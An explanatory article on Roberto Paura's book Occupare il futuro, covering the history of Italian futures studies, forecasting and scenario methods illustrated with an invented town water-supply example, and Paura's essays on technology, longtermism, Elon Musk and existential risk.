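# Roberto Paura's book Occupare il futuro on foresight and anticipation

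## What is Occupare il futuro, and who wrote it?

*Occupare il futuro* ("Occupying the future") is a 2022 book by the Italian science journalist Roberto Paura, published in Italian by Codice Edizioni. It is partly a history of how people have tried to predict and study the future, and partly a manifesto for using the methods they developed to imagine a society unlike the present one. Paura works in futures studies, which examines probable, possible and preferable futures and treats the future as open and plural. People in this field usually call themselves futurists, which in Italy can cause confusion with the unrelated art movement of the 1910s.

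### What the book covers

Codice, Paura's publisher, begins its description of the book by asking whether a science could let us know future events in the way that historians know past ones. A famous fictional example is psychohistory, the mathematical science of mass behaviour that Isaac Asimov invented for his *Foundation* stories. Asimov's psychohistorians cannot predict what one person will do, but they can calculate the course of a galactic empire, much as a physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. According to Codice, the dream of such a science has influenced economists, political scientists, military strategists and cyberneticians, who study control and feedback in machines and societies.

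The dream is limited by human powers of prediction and the complexity of social systems. The idea that the future is not predetermined presents a different kind of obstacle. Better data and faster computers might improve prediction, but they cannot reveal the result of choices that nobody has made yet.

Paura then recounts how forecasting developed and which scenarios futurists have explored for global risks. (A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, considered alongside others and not meant as a prediction.) He also proposes that people use these same tools to imagine new possible futures. Codice calls the book a manifesto for recovering the ability to aspire to a future radically different from the present.

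The book's author, publisher, year and e-book ISBN (9791254500347) are publicly available, as is Codice's full description. The e-book's public listing has no subtitle, page count or table of contents. Apart from what reviewers report, readers need a copy of the book to see which risks Paura chose, how much space he gave each part and how he built his argument. The description is sales copy, so it is better evidence of the book's theme than of the quality of its reasoning. Paura has explained related ideas in interviews and essays, some of them later than the book. These are evidence of what he thought at the time, but the 2022 text may not make the same points.

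### Paura and his institute

Paura, born in 1986, studied international relations and nuclear physics and was finishing a history degree in May 2023, according to *All possible futures* (2023), an interview published by the lighting manufacturer iGuzzini. He doesn't claim any of these professions and told the interviewer that he likes to avoid over-specialising and that futures studies suited him because it is interdisciplinary. Science journalism also led him to it by introducing him to experts in many fields and persuading him that the future was an urgent subject that few people studied. His other books include *La fisica del tempo perduto* ("The physics of lost time").

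In 2013 Paura founded the Italian Institute for the Future in Naples. The education scholars Annacontini and Loiodice (2025) call him its co-founder and president in *Formare (a)i futuri*, a collection to which he contributed. The institute aims to improve public debate about coming challenges and the long-term strategies needed to meet them, according to a short profile titled *Italian Institute for the Future*. It produces scenarios, runs research observatories and hosts talks and workshops.

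Paura gave iGuzzini a more political account of the institute's purpose. He said it teaches methods to strengthen the "capacity for the future" of citizens, young people, businesses and institutions. By this he means knowing the global megatrends (large, slow changes such as population ageing) and having the tools to change the future or soften its bad effects instead of merely enduring it. He traced the goal to Alvin Toffler, the American writer of *Future Shock*, who wanted to democratise debate about the future.

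The institute does research, teaching and advocacy. The website of the Italian Institute for the Future's *Center for European Futures* announces a guide to twenty global megatrends and a handbook on digital skills for young people, which the institute produced with a partner in Albania on a European Union grant. Paura also founded *Futuri*, a journal in the field, and the institute holds a yearly conference in Naples. The Millennium Project's *Futures Studies Conference 2025 in Italy* (2025) calls the conference the institute's flagship event. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, helps to organise it through its Italian branch.

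### The Italian field before Paura

The institute's profile calls it the first Italian centre for futures studies, although the sociologist Eleonora Barbieri Masini had started a centre for social forecasting some forty years earlier. Her history of the field in *Interrogare il futuro. Gli studi sul futuro in Italia e Europa* (Barbieri Masini, 2000) begins in France, where Gaston Berger promoted *prospective*, looking ahead in order to act, and Bertrand de Jouvenel wrote of *futuribles*, the several futures that remain possible. Pietro Ferraro, a paper manufacturer, brought their work to Italy in his journal *Futuribili*, which ended when he died in 1974. Aurelio Peccei, a Fiat manager, co-founded the Club of Rome, which made computer models of global problems famous. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, known for his theory of probability, argued that economics needed utopia as a starting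 point.

Masini connected these people to the rest of the world. She told Cecilli (2017), in *Interview with Eleonora Barbieri Masini*, that in the 1970s she wrote to everyone she could find who worked on the subject. In 1973 her centre, part of a Catholic research institute called IRADES, organised a world conference in Rome that drew scholars from both sides of the Iron Curtain. IRADES closed abruptly two years later. By then Masini was secretary general of the new World Futures Studies Federation, and with Peccei's help she carried away its address list, because some members could have been in danger if the list had fallen into the wrong hands. She later served as the federation's president. Facioni (2022), in *Why the World Needs Futures Studies*, calls her "the mother of Futures Studies" and credits her with the discipline's first solid theoretical structure.

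Large companies used this early Italian work, but according to Barbieri Masini the debate around Ferraro's journal never reached politics. When Paura took up the subject around 2010, he found "very few people" in Italy working on it. *Il ruolo di Igor Bestuzhev-Lada nella progettazione istituzionale della previsione a Gorizia*, by the sociologist Gasparini (2017), describes a separate effort to build up forecasting studies in the north-east. Roberto Poli holds a UNESCO chair on anticipatory systems at the University of Trento and directs a master's course in social forecasting there, according to his *CV breve*. Poli and Paura were both on the board of the Italian futurists' association, and in 2019 they helped choose the papers for its meeting on the future of organisations (AFI, 2019).

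The Italian government has shown more interest in foresight since the book came out. The national school of administration published a study of strategic foresight with a chapter on Italy (SNA, 2025). Di Donato and Miggiano (2025) thank Paura among those who commented on *Una governance anticipante per l'Italia*, their proposal for building long-term thinking into Italian government.

### Probable, possible and preferable futures

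Forecasting means estimating what will happen, or how likely it is, usually from past data. Foresight means exploring several possible futures in a structured way to make better decisions now. In his 2025 essay for Annacontini and Loiodice, Paura follows Poli in matching forecasting to the probable future, foresight to possible futures, and anticipation to preferable futures. Anticipation means using ideas about the future to change what one does in the present.

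Masini used Italian primary schooling to explain the method to Cecilli. The method is to look back ten or twenty years, ask what has changed, and then compare alternative scenarios. Suppose a village primary school has sixty pupils, and births in the village have fallen for two decades. A forecaster extends the birth figures and estimates that thirty pupils will remain in ten years, too few to keep the school open. This is the probable future. A foresight exercise adds other possible futures, which may deserve a plan even if they are unlikely. Young families might move in to work remotely, the council might merge the school with one in the next valley, or the building might also house a clinic and evening classes.

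The preferable future is the one the villagers want after they have argued about it. If they want the school to stay open, they can work back from that aim to what they must do this year, perhaps renovating empty houses for families. They may well disagree, since parents could prefer a small school nearby while other taxpayers prefer a larger, cheaper one. Paura writes that even groups with similar cultures and values will choose different futures.

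He regards the move from probability to preferability as the founding step of futures studies. The move also creates a difficulty that forecasters can mostly avoid, because a later count can check the estimate of thirty pupils but cannot show whether the villagers wanted the right thing. Facioni, a sociologist affiliated with Paura's institute, argues that researchers who help decide today what will be best for people tomorrow cannot keep their values out of the work, and that declaring those values openly does not solve the problem. Her advice, which is cautious compared with a manifesto for radically different futures, is to confine such decisions to very specific situations or to needs that people will have in any future, such as clean water.

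What people want is often far from what is likely, and Paura uses climate change to illustrate this. Most people agree that emissions must fall sharply, he writes, yet the damage continues. One explanation he offers is that megatrends have so much inertia that a generation or two may barely shift them. The other is that small groups with political, economic or technological power can block what the majority wants. He thinks the truth probably lies between the two.

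### Why Paura rejects "futurology"

Many people call all of this futurology, a word coined by the German political scientist Ossip Flechtheim. Masini told Cecilli that the word is a mistake because it suggests a single way of looking at a single future. Paura went further, telling iGuzzini that futurology "naively believes there is a foreseeable future out there", whereas futures studies has for about fifty years examined how probable, possible and preferable futures depend on one another.

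Paura makes the argument more fully in his 2025 essay in the Annacontini and Loiodice volume. We may be unsure about the past because records are missing, or about the present because we lack data, but in both cases there is a fact to find. Paura holds that uncertainty about the future is different because the future is still open, so there is no fact to find yet. A futurologist who treats the future as a gap in the data will look for laws to fill it. Paura replies, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that the study of society yields trends, which, unlike laws of nature, can change when the conditions behind them change. World population growth, for instance, seemed unstoppable for decades.

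Paura's main historical target is the RAND Corporation, the American defence think tank. In the 1950s its researchers set out to build a "general theory of the future" using game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and cybernetics. In *About the history of Futures Studies*, a chapter in a 2024 handbook, Paura traces this thinking back to nineteenth-century positivism, whose followers hoped to find laws of society like those of physics.

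Einstein's special relativity raises an objection to the open future, since some philosophers read it as implying that future events are as real as past ones. Paura again answers with Popper, who argued that even a demon with unlimited powers of calculation could not fully predict an event, because by the time it had gathered all the information it needed, the event would already be in its past. This is a good argument that nobody can fully know the future, but a weaker one that the future does not yet exist, since someone who believes in a fixed future can accept that we have no way of knowing it. The villagers don't need to resolve this dispute. They cannot know their school's fate in advance, and their decisions will help determine it.

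Paura concludes that futures studies is not a science, because it has no universal laws and two groups that follow the same method will produce different results. Facioni is less willing to stop calling it a science. She would judge a study of the future by the rigour of its process, a standard that a careful forecast can meet before anyone knows whether it came true.

The line between futurology and futures studies is less clear in practice than in Paura's essay. Codice's description of his book uses the word *futurologi* for the people who studied global risks. Futures studies also still includes forecasting, as the first of its three dimensions. And according to Facioni, RAND developed both scenarios and the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert opinion, which Paura still lists among the tools of his trade.

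## What can foresight do if the future cannot be predicted?

Codice's description of Paura's book compares a science of the future with history, but historians work from what past events left behind, such as letters, tax records and ruins. Future events have left no such evidence, so a science of the future would need laws that predict later conditions from present ones, like those Isaac Asimov gave his psychohistorians.

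### Psychohistory and its admirers

In Asimov's *Foundation* stories, the mathematician Hari Seldon calculates that the Galactic Empire will fall and that thirty thousand years of chaos will follow. He cannot save the empire, but he finds an intervention that would shorten the chaos to a thousand years. His method, psychohistory, works only if the population is very large and people don't know what has been calculated, because knowing might change how they act. Seldon's plan still goes wrong when the Mule, a mutant who can control other people's emotions, conquers much of the galaxy, because Seldon could not use laws about crowds to predict one exceptional man.

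A theory that predicts a crisis and shows where a small push would do most good could appeal to planners. The economist Paul Krugman read the novels as a teenager and wanted to be one of Asimov's social scientists. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Paul Krugman* (2008), he calls economics the closest available career, though it "doesn't work that good". He does credit it with some successful predictions. For example, models of why industries cluster led him to expect that European integration would make national economies more specialised, and he says that it did. He was predicting only the direction of change under a stated condition, which is much less than Seldon could predict.

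Governments also wanted forecasts. Andersson (2012) traces forecasting to planning between the world wars and to the older practice of national accounting, which adds up what a country produces and earns. By the late 1960s, economists, computer scientists and sociologists were trying to study the future scientifically and steer society towards better futures. McCray (2012), in *Psycho-Historicizing the Future*, compares them to Seldon.

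There is less evidence that Asimov influenced military strategists, who are also on Codice's list. *The view from outer space*, an article on science fiction and Cold War politics, likens RAND's nuclear war games to *Foundation* because the players had no data from a nuclear war. One of them said that designing a game was "more akin to writing an historical novel than proving an algebraic theorem". Asimov wrote a book with a RAND engineer in 1964, but it was about habitable planets and stayed very close to the engineer's original report.

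### Three obstacles to prediction

Of the three obstacles that Codice mentions, our limited ability to predict is the easiest to address. Even a simple forecast can go badly wrong if it starts from a slightly wrong number. If a forecaster thinks a country of one million people is growing by 1 per cent a year, she will expect 1.64 million after fifty years. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent, there will be 2.11 million. Better data would reduce this kind of error.

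Better data help less when a system is complex. In his lecture slides *A 1st understanding of ANTICIPATION*, Poli (2018) distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was complicated rather than complex, because it had a clear goal and its managers understood the basic principles. In a complex system, a change in one part feeds back on the others, and the parts together behave in ways that nobody could work out by studying each one separately. To illustrate the difference, Poli cites research in which fewer than 20 per cent of large engineering projects finished on time, on budget and with the intended functions. Complexity is a plausible cause, although optimistic budgets and bad management could produce similar figures.

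An open future is a harder obstacle because people can react to a forecast. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described prophecies that come true because people believe them. If a council announces that falling births will close the village school within ten years, young families may move elsewhere, and the school will close sooner. But the announcement may instead alarm the villagers into attracting new families, so that the school survives and the forecast proves wrong.

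Asimov avoided this problem by having his psychohistorians keep their results secret. Paura cannot do the same, because he wants citizens to debate the future, act on what they learn, and so change the behaviour that foresight describes.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a famous example of how a model can be useful without predicting what will happen. The Club of Rome commissioned the study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Donella and Dennis Meadows. The team built a computer model linking population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution, and ran it to 2100.

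Their standard run assumed that the world would keep growing under the same physical, economic and social rules as before. Before 2100, industry used up its resources, output fell, and then population fell. When the team doubled the resources, growth lasted longer, but pollution caused the collapse instead. In another run, the world limited both population and industry from 1975 and adopted cleaner technology, and the system settled into a steady state. When the team delayed those policies until 2000, the steady state did not last.

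Comparing the runs is more informative than reading any one of them as a prophecy. The comparison suggests that delay makes the outcome worse and that solving one shortage may only expose the next. These conclusions still depend on the model's equations, and economists objected that the model made too little allowance for rising prices leading people to save or replace scarce materials. A run to 2100 shows what a set of assumptions implies, so critics can dispute those assumptions now.

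Paura told iGuzzini that futures studies was founded on this study, but the field as a whole is older. Seefried quotes the RAND mathematician Olaf Helmer writing in 1967 that there are "a multitude of possible futures", with probabilities that people can estimate and to some extent manipulate. The Club of Rome did make the environment central to the field, and Paura sees a similar approach in the scenarios of the UN's climate panel, which combine economic and political models with environmental change. In an editorial for issue 23 of his journal *Futuri*, he contrasts the study's horizon of more than a century with present-day analyses, which rarely look beyond ten years. Poli recommends in his slides looking at least twenty years ahead, partly to leave time to act.

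### How a town might plan its water supply

In the 2023 interview, Paura listed analysis of historical series, Delphi surveys, horizon scanning and scenarios as the main methods of his field. Suppose, in an example whose figures are all invented, that a town council in 2025 wants to know whether there will be enough water in 2045.

Forecasters can project a **trend** from a historical series, or time series, which is a set of measurements of the same thing over time. The town used 8 million litres of water a day in 2005 and 10 million in 2025. Demand will reach 12 million in 2045 if it keeps rising by the same amount each year, or 12.5 million if it keeps rising by the same percentage. The reservoir can supply 11 million litres a day in a dry year. On the straight-line forecast, the town will therefore run short in dry years after 2035, and a dry year in 2045 would leave it short by 1 million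 litres a day. This gives the council a baseline and a rough deadline, but the calculation assumes that the reservoir will supply as much in 2045 as it does today.

The council puts that assumption to a panel of experts in a Delphi survey. Helmer developed the method at RAND to replace what he called the "haphazard intuitive gambles" of isolated futurists, according to the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*. (Helmer co-founded this American institute, which is not the one Paura runs.) The experts answer a question separately. An organiser sends everyone the answers and the reasons for them, without names, and the experts answer again. Anonymity allows a junior engineer to contradict a professor, and the professor to back down without embarrassment.

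The town asks seven experts how many million litres a day the reservoir will supply in a dry year in 2045.

| Round | Estimates, lowest to highest | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 8, 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5, 11 | 9.5 | 7 to 11 |
| 2 | 7.5, 8, 8.5, 8.5, 9, 9, 10 | 8.5 | 7.5 to 10 |

Between the rounds, the expert who answered 7 explains that silt is filling the reservoir and that less snowmelt now feeds it in spring. Several others, who had not considered the silt, lower their estimates. The median falls to 8.5 million litres a day, which raises the expected shortage in 2045 from 1 million to 3.5 million.

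The panel has added knowledge that the demand figures lacked, but its agreement does not prove it right. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early Delphi study in which Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, but nobody has been able to check these estimates. The town should therefore keep the whole range from its second round rather than plan on the median alone.

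**Horizon scanning.** So far the council has asked only about things it already knew to be important. Horizon scanning means searching a wide range of sources to follow megatrends, notice new developments and think of possible wild cards, which are unlikely events that would have a very large effect. Paura also calls these "black swans", but that term usually means events that take people by surprise, so it hardly fits events the council has already listed.

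Council staff read research, local news and planning applications. They find that the population is ageing, that a tomato cannery may move to the town and that recycling waste water is getting cheaper. They also list one wild card, a chemical spill that closes the reservoir for a summer. According to Poli, the worst mistake a futurist can make is to confuse a megatrend with a situation that is still undecided. Ageing is a megatrend that the council can do little about, but the cannery's move is undecided, so the council can still negotiate. To prepare for a spill, the council needs an emergency water supply more than a precise estimate of the probability.

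Paura calls **scenarios** the final stage of any analysis of the future. McCray traces their history from Herman Kahn's simulations of nuclear war to the oil company Shell, which used them during the energy crises of the 1970s. The council chooses two important things it cannot predict: how dry the climate will become and whether the town will grow. For supply, it uses the ends of the panel's second range, 10 and 7.5 million litres. For demand, it uses 9 million litres if young people leave and 13 million if the cannery comes and brings new residents.

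| Scenario for 2045 | Supply in a dry year | Demand | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild climate, shrinking town | 10 | 9 | 1 spare |
| Mild climate, growing town | 10 | 13 | 3 short |
| Dry climate, shrinking town | 7.5 | 9 | 1.5 short |
| Dry climate, growing town | 7.5 | 13 | 5.5 short |

*All figures are in millions of litres a day.*

The council can now test a plan against several futures. A new pipeline carrying 3.5 million litres would match the earlier single estimate, but it would be unnecessary if the weather is mild and the town shrinks, and too small if the weather is dry and the town grows.

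Someone still has to choose the uncertainties, and that choice may reflect the interests of whoever pays for the work. In the late 1980s the consulting firm Global Business Network offered its clients three scenarios for the world economy: free-market growth, rival trading blocs and general instability. McCray says the firm and its clients, which included AT&T and Volvo, clearly favoured free-market growth. The water company might likewise prefer scenarios in which the town needs a large pipeline.

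**Working back from a preferred future.** Paura also uses scenarios to identify a preferable future. After a public debate, most residents agree that in 2045 they want no rationing, even in a dry year, and no new dam on the river. The council works out how it could cover the largest shortage, 5.5 million litres, without rationing or a dam. Repairing leaks and installing more efficient taps and irrigation would each save 1 million litres. Recycled waste water could supply 2 million to the cannery and nearby farms, and a pipe from the next valley could bring 1.5 million.

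The council then works backwards from 2045. For the pipe and the recycling plant to be running by then, engineers must start designing them by 2035 and builders must start work by 2040. In 2025 the council can begin repairing leaks, which is worthwhile in every scenario, and reserve land for the pipe. It puts off the expensive commitments until it knows more, but agrees to start designing the recycling plant early if the cannery gets its permit or the reservoir's dry-year supply falls below 9 million litres.

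### Anticipation

If the council had not acted on the scenarios, it would have done foresight but not anticipation. In his slides, Poli describes one part of anticipation as translating forecasts and foresight into action. Poli (2024), in *Handbook of Future Studies*, calls it the decision-making component of futures studies. The town anticipates when it reserves land in 2025 because of a shortage that might occur in 2045.

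Poli explains that the information used in anticipation comes from a model, which may be a theory, a guess, a hope or a fear. The model exists now, so although he writes of information "coming from the future", the future does not affect the present. The theory of anticipation extends beyond futures studies to all living things. For example, a tree that drops its leaves as the days shorten is preparing for cold that has not yet arrived.

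Paura finds an early version of the idea in the Italian philosopher Raffaello Franchini, who published a theory of prediction in 1964. The *Futuri* editorial quotes Franchini's complaint that a group in power has no interest in knowing the future, only in keeping its power. Franchini instead proposed "a science of anticipation, of the individual, of the exceptional, of the new", which would interpret a situation that is still developing and in which we must act.

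Both men connect thinking about the future with action, but Franchini's passage is also political criticism. By Poli's definition, a water company that used the town's scenarios to protect its monopoly would also be practising anticipation. Paura needs more than the concept of anticipation to support his manifesto, and in the same editorial he warns against merely "using" the future.

### Can a scenario be wrong?

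The council's four scenarios range from a small surplus to a severe shortage, so someone could claim that they covered almost anything that happens by 2045. Karl Popper, on whom Paura relies elsewhere, held that a scientific theory must rule something out, and a set of scenarios this broad rules out very little.

Unlike Paura, Carolina Facioni still calls futures studies a science, and she defends that view in the same issue of *Futuri*. She begins with a 1948 model by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in which a scientist explains an event by deriving it from general laws and particular conditions. The same derivation, made before the event, is a prediction. Facioni replies, as Paura does to the futurologists, that societies have no such laws, so the model cannot be the standard for any social science.

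Her own standard is rigour rather than results, and it rests partly on Merton's work. A forecast can influence its own result, and nobody can be sure of all the causes of an event. If the town's residents hear that demand will reach 12 million litres and start saving water, demand may reach only 10 million, but the forecaster may still have done good work.

Her point about Merton is a good reason not to judge a forecaster by one public forecast, but a weaker reason to ignore results altogether. When a meteorologist gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them, and the forecasts do not affect the rain. Researchers can also keep a forecast about society from affecting the outcome by sealing it until the outcome is known.

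Facioni also draws support from Bruno de Finetti, who treated probability as a person's degree of belief rather than a property of the event. She compares the agreement at the end of a Delphi survey to his idea of exchangeability, which she describes as the point at which people will no longer change their probabilities. In de Finetti's mathematics, however, a person judges a series of results exchangeable if their order does not affect their joint probability. People who share that judgement will usually move closer to agreement as they observe the same results. Delphi experts may see only one another's opinions, which is a much weaker reason to trust their agreement. De Finetti ran contests in which people gave probabilities for football matches, and he scored their forecasts against the results.

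Rigour is also not enough by itself, since an astrologer can follow a strict procedure. The better answer to the objection is that a scenario contains claims that people can test separately. Engineers can measure whether silt is filling the reservoir as fast as the panel expected, and in 2035 the council can compare demand with the trend. But to find out whether the scenarios were worth making, researchers would have to check whether towns that planned with them coped better with drought than similar towns that did not.

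## What does Paura say about technology, AI and existential risk?

Codice's description of Paura's book does not mention artificial intelligence or name the global risks the book covers. The book came out in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only that November, so Paura probably finished writing before the public argument about chatbots began. This section takes his views from the iGuzzini interview and from three essays published between 2019 and 2025 in the Italian online magazine *Quaderni d'Altri Tempi*. All three essays review other people's books, so some of their claims are Paura's own and others are ones he repeats with approval.

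### The 2019 essay on Martin Rees

Paura (2019) begins *Interpretare il futuro?* by discussing a book by Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and highlights its opening warning that technology will not save us by itself. Rees accepts that technology has given most people longer, healthier and better-educated lives. But he also points to the large gap between the thousand richest people and the poorest billion, which states could narrow but have not.

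Rees was one of the first writers to popularise the idea of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The dangers he describes include nuclear war, terrorists with engineered diseases, and superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Rees expects that, without firm regulation, scientists will produce something like a second Manhattan Project.

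Paura's diagnosis is more political and draws on the historians Christophe Bonneuil and Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, who show that people understood some of the damage done by industry very early. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, wrote in 1832 that steam engines were constantly releasing carbonic acid into the air. Ignorance therefore cannot explain why the damage continued, and the two historians blame those who silenced scientific warnings and social protest. Paura concludes that "turbo-capitalism" is responsible for environmental destruction, growing inequality and the existential risks of technology. That is too broad, at least for existential risks, because governments, one of them communist, built the first nuclear weapons.

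The third book, by the American writer Peter Frase, supports a more careful version of the argument. Frase assumes that machines will do most of the work, then asks whether resources will be abundant or scarce and whether society will be equal or hierarchical.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: everyone shares what the machines make | Rentism: owners of patents and copyrights charge everyone else |
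| **Scarcity** | Socialism: communities share and recycle what is left | Exterminism: the rich retreat to safety and let the rest die |

Automation is the same in all four futures, so it cannot explain the difference between the left column and the right. Politics does that.

### Techno-realism and the colonisation of the future

In May 2023, shortly after Italy temporarily blocked ChatGPT, iGuzzini's interviewer asked Paura whether his field placed any hope in technology. He divided futurists into two camps. Techno-optimists believe technology will eventually solve all of humanity's problems and bring abundance, perhaps even immortality. Techno-realists, including Paura himself, distrust this rhetoric and worry about the power big technology companies have gathered.

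Someone could hold both positions, because the optimists are predicting what technology will achieve and Paura's realists are objecting to who controls it. For example, a person could expect AI to cure most diseases and still want voters, not shareholders, to decide how to use it. Paura himself told the interviewer that technology typically develops exponentially, which allows futurists to predict its "enormous impact" on society. Most techno-optimists would agree with this forecast, which is surprisingly confident given that Paura insists elsewhere that trends are not laws.

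His more distinctive charge is that Big Tech is colonising the future, by which he means that its vision is crowding out the alternatives. In 2019 he complained of a single "hegemonic" future of endless growth and ever-faster computer chips, imposed by a rich, white, male and Western 1 per cent. By 2023 he was blaming the technology companies directly. A press article about one of his public talks took its headline from the charge, according to *Roberto Paura a Trieste*, a notice from SISSA, the research institute that arranged the interview.

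Paura describes how this might work in an April 2023 essay on Elon Musk. He writes that Musk imposes his vision of the future first through money, then through technology, then through a social network, and perhaps one day through active politics. Musk campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024 and worked in his administration the following year, so Paura was right about his methods. It is harder to show that Musk or anyone else has crowded out other visions. Researchers would need to find out what futures people can imagine and whether the range has narrowed as the companies have grown. Paura offers no such evidence, and some of his examples suggest that other visions are doing reasonably well. He notes, for example, that Italy has amended its constitution to protect the interests of future generations.

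Paura denies that any of this makes him a Luddite. The denial is fair, since he told iGuzzini that he wants people to choose what technology is for and to use it for "real human emancipation".

### The argument against Musk's longtermism

The April essay, *Il problema con Elon Musk e con il lungotermismo*, reviews a critical book on Musk by the journalist Fabio Chiusi. Chiusi accuses Musk of technological solutionism, which treats human problems as if engineers could calculate the answers and sees politics mainly as an obstacle to progress. Paura agrees, but he thinks the same is true of most Silicon Valley leaders. He thinks Musk differs from them because of his longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

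Paura presents the longtermist case roughly as follows:

1. Future generations count as much as people alive today.
2. Our fundamental moral aim should therefore be to preserve humanity's potential over the long term.
3. Governments should therefore give priority to reducing existential risks.
4. A risk that could kill everyone must always come before one that could kill 99 per cent of people.
5. An asteroid strike therefore matters more than climate change, even though climate change is far more probable.

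He finds the last two steps the most troubling, but adds that longtermists' views are less clear-cut. The philosopher William MacAskill writes at length about the benefits of cutting carbon emissions, and the philosopher Toby Ord rates climate change as a much greater existential risk than asteroids.

Paura quotes three of the odds of existential catastrophe this century that Ord gives in *The Precipice* (2020). One of Paura's figures differs from the one in Ord's summary table.

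| Source of risk | Odds Paura quotes | Odds in Ord's summary table |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 150 million | About 1 in 1 million, including comets |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |

(Unaligned AI means AI whose goals conflict with human values.) The figure of 1 in 150 million also comes from Ord's book, but there it is the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth. Paura reads it as the chance of extinction. So does Newberry (2021) at one point in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, although he also says that scientists do not agree that such an impact would wipe out humanity.

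The mistake barely weakens Paura's argument. On the odds he quotes, climate change is 150,000 times as likely as an asteroid to cause an existential catastrophe, and on the odds in the table, 1,000 times as likely. Ord does not accept step 5 in either case.

A bigger problem is that the three odds rest on very different evidence. According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, astronomers have probably found every asteroid more than ten kilometres across, and none of these will hit us this century. Human history also limits how large the natural risks can be. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 per cent in each, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion.

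Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Ord starts from an impression of a risk and adjusts it as he considers the evidence, so his 1 in 10 is an informed personal judgement. It makes up more than half of his total of 1 in 6, which appears in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that Ord warns readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective. He means them to give only the right order of magnitude.

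### A longtermist reply

In the Italian translation of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill summarises his case in three claims: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better. None of these requires ignoring probability, so a longtermist could reject the word "always" in step 4 and instead multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that would kill 99 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, after which the survivors would rebuild. The expected loss is about 79 million lives. A second disaster would kill everyone and prevent all later generations from being born. Newberry estimates that about 100 trillion people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. A 1 in 1 million chance of losing them is an expected loss of 100 million lives, so the second disaster is more urgent.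 If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss falls to 10 million lives and the first disaster is more urgent.

The reply is weaker when the estimated number of future lives is larger. Newberry estimates around 10²⁷ future lives if humanity could spread through the solar system. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would then outweigh the near-certain death of almost everyone alive today. He calculates on the same assumption that each dollar spent on looking for asteroids could be expected to save around 500 million future lives. Paura is wrong that longtermists must always put extinction first, but those who use estimates this large will nearly always do so.

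Longtermists can also defend asteroid detection without appealing to the distant future. Newberry estimates that the search has cost $600 million. Before it began, there was about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of an impact by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide, which might kill 1.9 billion people. He assumes that early warning gives us a 1 in 20 chance of preventing those deaths. On these figures, the search saves 19,000 lives on average, at about $31,600 each.

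The 1 in 20 figure is only a placeholder, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. At 1 in 1,000, saving a life would cost about $1.6 million, still far less than the $9 million value that governments often assign to a life. But the best traditional charities can save a life for about $3,500, so someone who cares only about people alive today could reasonably give to them first.

### What Paura wants to keep

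Paura would probably not object to the asteroid search. In the Musk essay, he asks whether worrying about an unlikely impact is really so eccentric, and recalls that people dismissed as alarmism both Bill Gates's warnings about a pandemic and the Club of Rome's warnings about growth. He mainly fears that critics of Musk will reject all long-term thinking along with Musk's version of it.

To show what they would lose, he points to an Oxford commission that in 2013 called for institutions to take more account of future generations. Its members included the economist Amartya Sen and the former Chilean president Michelle Bachelet. The commission came from the same Oxford school as the institute run by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who developed the idea of existential risk. Paura treats falling birth rates, one of Musk's obsessions, similarly. He thinks societies really are unprepared for them,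 but warns that a smaller, richer population could still do more damage to the environment.

Paura is much less sympathetic to Musk's priorities. He says there is "no doubt" that Musk cares more about settling Mars as a spare planet than about supporting the move away from fossil fuels, and attributes this to longtermism. Ord's estimates give little support for prioritizing Mars, because a colony there would be most useful after something like an asteroid impact, which Ord considers very unlikely, and it might offer no protection from a hostile superintelligence.

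Paura also repeats Chiusi's complaint about Musk and AI. Musk calls for regulation, helped to found OpenAI and gave money to groups that study the dangers of superintelligence. But according to Chiusi, he was absent from the debate over the European Union's AI law and ignored campaigns against biometric surveillance and discrimination by algorithms. This is a good criticism of Musk, but it does not show that the danger he talks about is imaginary.

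Paura writes that superintelligence is not around the corner and may never arrive. He then asks whether it is necessarily bad to consider the risks of future AI, provided that this does not come at the expense of present problems. That condition is difficult to meet. If a ministry has ten AI specialists and assigns two of them to future risks, it has only eight left to investigate present problems such as discrimination. Paura does not say how many it should assign. Some measures would avoid the choice by addressing both, such as requiring companies to test their systems for unfair decisions and dangerous abilities before release.

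### Is generative AI unable to produce anything new?

By June 2025 Paura's tone had become gloomier. In *La grande (dis)illusione tra IA e next big thing* he complains that generative AI has not changed the world as its promoters promised. He calls it extractive because companies train it on other people's work, often copyrighted, without crediting or paying them. He also calls it derivative, describing the systems as "statistical variants of ourselves" that are faster but make our mistakes. He says anyone can recognise their writing within a few lines, but he cites no test of this.

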